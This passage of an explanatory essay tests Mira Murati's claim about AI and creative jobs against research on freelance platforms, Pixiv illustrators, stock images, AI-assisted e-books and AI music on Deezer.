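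The card company might instead keep the illustrator on to run the AI tool and choose among the results. The illustrator would then keep the income and learn some judgement, though not much drawing. But that decision is up to the company, which wants to get its borders cheaply.

A defender of Murati could reply that selling mediocre borders is an odd way to pay for an artist's education, and that grants or apprenticeships would be better. They probably would be, but someone has to set them up and fund them. Until then, the template job, at least in this case, is worth more than its output because it also helps to produce an experienced illustrator. The publishers who will want that illustrator in ten years have no say in the card company's decision.

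### Murati's position in 2026

Murati has made collaboration between people and AI the main focus of Thinking Machines Lab. In May 2026 the company previewed what it calls interaction models, which take in sound, video and text continuously and can respond while the user is still talking. Most AI models wait for the user to finish and then take in nothing new while they answer. The company's *Interaction Models* presents this limitation as one reason people are losing their place in work that still needs them, because "the interface has no room for them".

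At Dartmouth, Murati had connected lost jobs with poor output, whereas her company now puts much of the blame on the design of AI products. This explanation is kinder to workers, and also convenient for a company developing an alternative. It is plausible for a film editor who wants to correct a scene while the AI is making it, but less so for the card company, which may prefer not to discuss its borders with anyone.

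CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety* quotes Murati telling Bloomberg in June 2026 that the more durable way to advance AI was to keep humans in the loop "for as long as we can". She wasn't satisfied with the phrase "humans in the loop" because it sounded like a checkpoint where a person signs something off. In CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on human-AI collaboration*, she preferred the image of a tandem bicycle, on which both riders pedal and the stronger one may pedal harder uphill. In *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*, she also described advanced AI as a tool for thought, like the numerals that replaced Roman ones and made multiplication easy enough for a child.

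She hoped for the same thing at Dartmouth, where she expected AI to expand people's creativity, but she now has a more definite idea of how to achieve it. Her words "for as long as we can" allow for a time when people can no longer contribute, but an employer who has to pay for both riders may decide much sooner that one is enough.

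## What has happened to creative work since the remark

There is now some evidence on the three predictions behind Murati's remark: that AI would remove creative jobs, that the jobs lost would be those that produced poor work, and that creators would benefit from using AI as a tool. Most of this evidence comes from online marketplaces, which record who was hired and what sold. Economists know much less about staff jobs, and less still about artists' total earnings from their work.

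### Work lost to AI

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early displacement, meaning the loss of paid work because a buyer uses AI instead. A client who buys one logo or article at a time can just stop buying. A staff designer also goes to meetings and deals with clients, and AI can't yet take over all of those tasks, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*.

In *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job postings on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. In the eight months after ChatGPT came out, postings for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with work less exposed to AI. Some coverage of Murati's remark quoted a 21% figure, apparently from this paper, but that figure combines writing with software and engineering, so it does not measure creative work alone. In an earlier version of the paper, the fall for writing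 alone was 30%. After image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared, postings fell by 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

All of these falls are relative to postings for data entry, video and audio work, which the researchers considered less exposed. For example, on the paper's averages, writing postings fell by roughly 39% after ChatGPT's release, while postings for the less exposed work fell by roughly 12%. If writing had also fallen by 12%, about 88 of every 100 postings would have remained. About 61 did, which is 30% fewer, and the researchers attribute that gap to ChatGPT.

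The comparison controls for anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown when interest rates rose, but not for causes that hit writing and design harder. If companies cut their advertising budgets, for instance, they would order less copy and fewer graphics but still need people to fill in spreadsheets. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* mentions the crisis in the games industry as another possible cause. That might explain some of the fall in 3D modelling but is unlikely to explain the fall in writing.

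Demirci and colleagues have one good piece of evidence that AI was responsible. They counted Google searches that paired "ChatGPT" with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing", and found that postings fell most for the types of work where these searches had grown most. Advertising cuts wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The true effect could be larger than they estimate, since AI can do some data entry too.

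As few as a quarter of the postings on the platform led to a hire, so postings don't show how much work freelancers got. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) tracked the jobs and earnings of about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. Designers and artists had almost the same losses after the image generators came out.

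The 2% probably looks small partly because many freelancers get no job in a typical month. A writer's chance of getting at least one fell by 1.2 percentage points, a relative drop of about a tenth. Hui and colleagues could not track people who had closed their accounts or tell whether anyone made up the lost income elsewhere.

In more recent data, the losses appear to have grown. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, examined 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each type of work's exposure by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. Translation scored highest. They estimate that freelancers in the most exposed work won 7.0% fewer contracts after ChatGPT's release than those in unexposed work, and 9.6% fewer in the final year. The estimate comes from a trend across all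 categories, including accounting and software, so it doesn't measure the effect on translators alone. The scores cover only language models, so photography counts as almost unexposed even though image generators compete directly with photographers.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that total demand for freelance work rose after ChatGPT's release, but that the growth was limited to skills that ChatGPT complements or does not affect. The study sorted more than 3 million job postings, from about a year either side of the release, into 116 groups of skills. Demand for writing and translation fell, and short jobs declined most, according to the summary of the study in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

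For illustrators, the best evidence comes from Pixiv, a website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. NovelAI, an image generator suited to that style, came out in October 2022. By November, AI-generated work made up about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics, because AI struggled to keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore compares illustrators with comic artists. Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial pages cut theirs by 14.3%.

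Illustrators and comic artists use the same website, so a weak economy is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Uploads also fell more steeply among people who drew characters from series for which AI users had posted large numbers of pictures. Uploads don't measure income, but each illustration also received fewer bookmarks, and illustrators need that attention to find paying subscribers.

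These studies leave little doubt that AI has taken some freelance creative work. The evidence on employed artists is much less clear. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* compares artistic occupations using official US statistics from 2017 to 2024. If AI was driving pay down, composers' pay should have fallen behind dancers', because AI could help with a large share of a composer's tasks and almost none of a dancer's. Makridis found no such fall in the more exposed occupations. The results for employment were more mixed, with weaker growth in some of those occupations in 2023.

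Makridis does not take this as proof that artists are safe. In his summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, he notes that employers can change hiring and contracts before they change pay. His data also stop at the end of 2024, before AI could do much of what it can do now.

Payroll records up to June 2026 fit that explanation, though they cover the whole US economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no general loss of jobs to AI. But since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in occupations highly exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones, leaving the first group about 19% behind the second. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and experienced workers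 showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they allowed for interest rates and remote work, and when they left out technology firms. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of it appeared before AI was widely used, so they do not say that AI caused it. If creative occupations follow the same pattern, the people most affected will be beginners who need routine work to learn on.

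In film and television, job losses from other causes are easy to mistake for the effects of AI. Studios had cut back after years of heavy spending on streaming, and the 2023 strikes stopped much of the remaining production for months. Otis College's *Report on the Creative Economy* concluded in 2026 that AI was not responsible for recent job losses in California's creative economy.

### The quality of the lost work

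None of these economists examined the lost work itself to judge its quality. They had to rely on proxies, such as a freelancer's ratings, and their results are mixed.

Hui and colleagues compared Upwork freelancers by past earnings, success rate, hourly rate and whether they had the site's "Top Rated" badge. None of these protected freelancers from losses, although highly rated freelancers should have lost less than others if AI took only poor work. There were signs that the best freelancers lost more, but many of the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

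Siddiq and Zhang found something similar over a longer period. Before ChatGPT, freelancers whose experience, qualifications and reviews appealed to clients won many more contracts than those with weaker profiles. This advantage then shrank by about 6% in the most exposed work, and by about 10% in the year to March 2026. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers in that last year.

Critics of Murati's remark had predicted that managers would accept mediocre work to save money, and these results are consistent with that. But AI may also have helped weaker writers produce work as good as stronger writers', in which case clients lost nothing by hiring the cheaper ones. Siddiq and Zhang did not see the finished work, so they can't tell which happened.

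The evidence from stock images, which businesses and journalists license ready-made, is more favourable to Murati. In December 2022 a large marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it kept its ban on those featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and compared ordinary terms with brand names. They measured quality by training a model on older images to predict, from the picture alone, which ones would sell, so "quality" here means appeal to the buyers of 2022 and earlier.

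*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), presented in May, gives the latest results. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%, and sales of their images fell by 28%. The average quality of new images rose by 10% overall and by 2% among those made without AI, which suggests that the weaker sellers were leaving. Every image on the marketplace costs the same, so buyers who chose AI images weren't accepting lower quality for a lower price.

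Still, the departure of weak sellers probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sales. They presumably sold fewer images than average, so their leaving should have reduced total sales by a smaller percentage than the number of artists. The two fell by about the same percentage, which suggests that some better artists lost sales too.

The effect on variety is also mixed. Goldberg and Lam at first reported more variety across the marketplace but less among images made without AI. In the newer results, AI images tend to resemble one another, and artists working without AI have moved into niches.

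The mixed results make more sense if AI removes simple jobs first, regardless of who does them. Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs still offered after ChatGPT's release were more complex and better paid. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of online design contests in which an automated system quickly took over the simple ones. Many lower-ranked designers left, while higher-ranked designers continued with more complex contests.

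When simple jobs disappear, an excellent copywriter who makes a living from product descriptions is very vulnerable, as is a weak designer. This is closer to what Murati wrote about repetitive tasks in her 22 June post than to what she said at Dartmouth about quality.

### AI as a tool for creators

Working faster makes a designer better off only if clients don't respond by paying less or doing the job themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used AI, 16 said it was replacing work, and 13 were in both groups. One, who runs a marketing agency, said AI had made him more productive. A graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now took at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. Both men could easily be right, though 30 interviews are weak evidence of how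 common either experience is.

In the United States, about one in four artists told Gallup that they used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers generally. Makridis found that artists used it more than other workers did to generate ideas, much as Murati had hoped, but he found no clear rise in their pay. Artists in occupations exposed to AI earned slightly more in 2023, but the gain faded in 2024. Their working hours rose and stayed higher, which may not benefit them if their pay does not rise too. The increase in hours began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else probably started it.

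Goldberg estimates that admitting AI to the stock-image marketplace raised the number of new images by 136%, the number of active artists by 47% and total sales by 82%. Sales grew faster than the number of artists, so the average seller probably did better, even though each image had a smaller chance of selling. But AI can expand a market without helping the people already working in it, and many of these gains may have gone to newcomers. Kim and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of established creators on Pixiv took up AI as a main tool.

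Established authors seem to have adapted better. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Authors who were already publishing before language models became available released more books and did not cut back on those they wrote without AI.

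That is some support for Murati's idea of AI as a tool, although releasing more books doesn't necessarily bring in more money when so many others are on sale. Average sales ranks and reader ratings worsened as the number of releases grew, mainly because of the books containing AI text. Most of the difference came from who wrote those books, so an experienced novelist who uses AI won't necessarily do as badly as the average suggests.

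*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) covers 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction sold on Amazon. Books with more than a quarter AI-generated text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, but still sold on a commercial scale. None of the books came with a disclosure about whether they contained AI text, so buyers had no easy way to avoid it.

Music has the widest gap between how much AI work is produced and how much of it finds an audience. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1–3% of streams. The share played by real listeners is even smaller, because Deezer has found that much of this streaming is fraudulent, usually bots playing the tracks to collect royalties.

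These figures may overstate how much listeners avoid AI music, because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. A new human musician would also struggle to find an audience under the same conditions. Deezer's count also leaves out songs that musicians made partly with AI, and those musicians best fit Murati's description of people collaborating with a tool.
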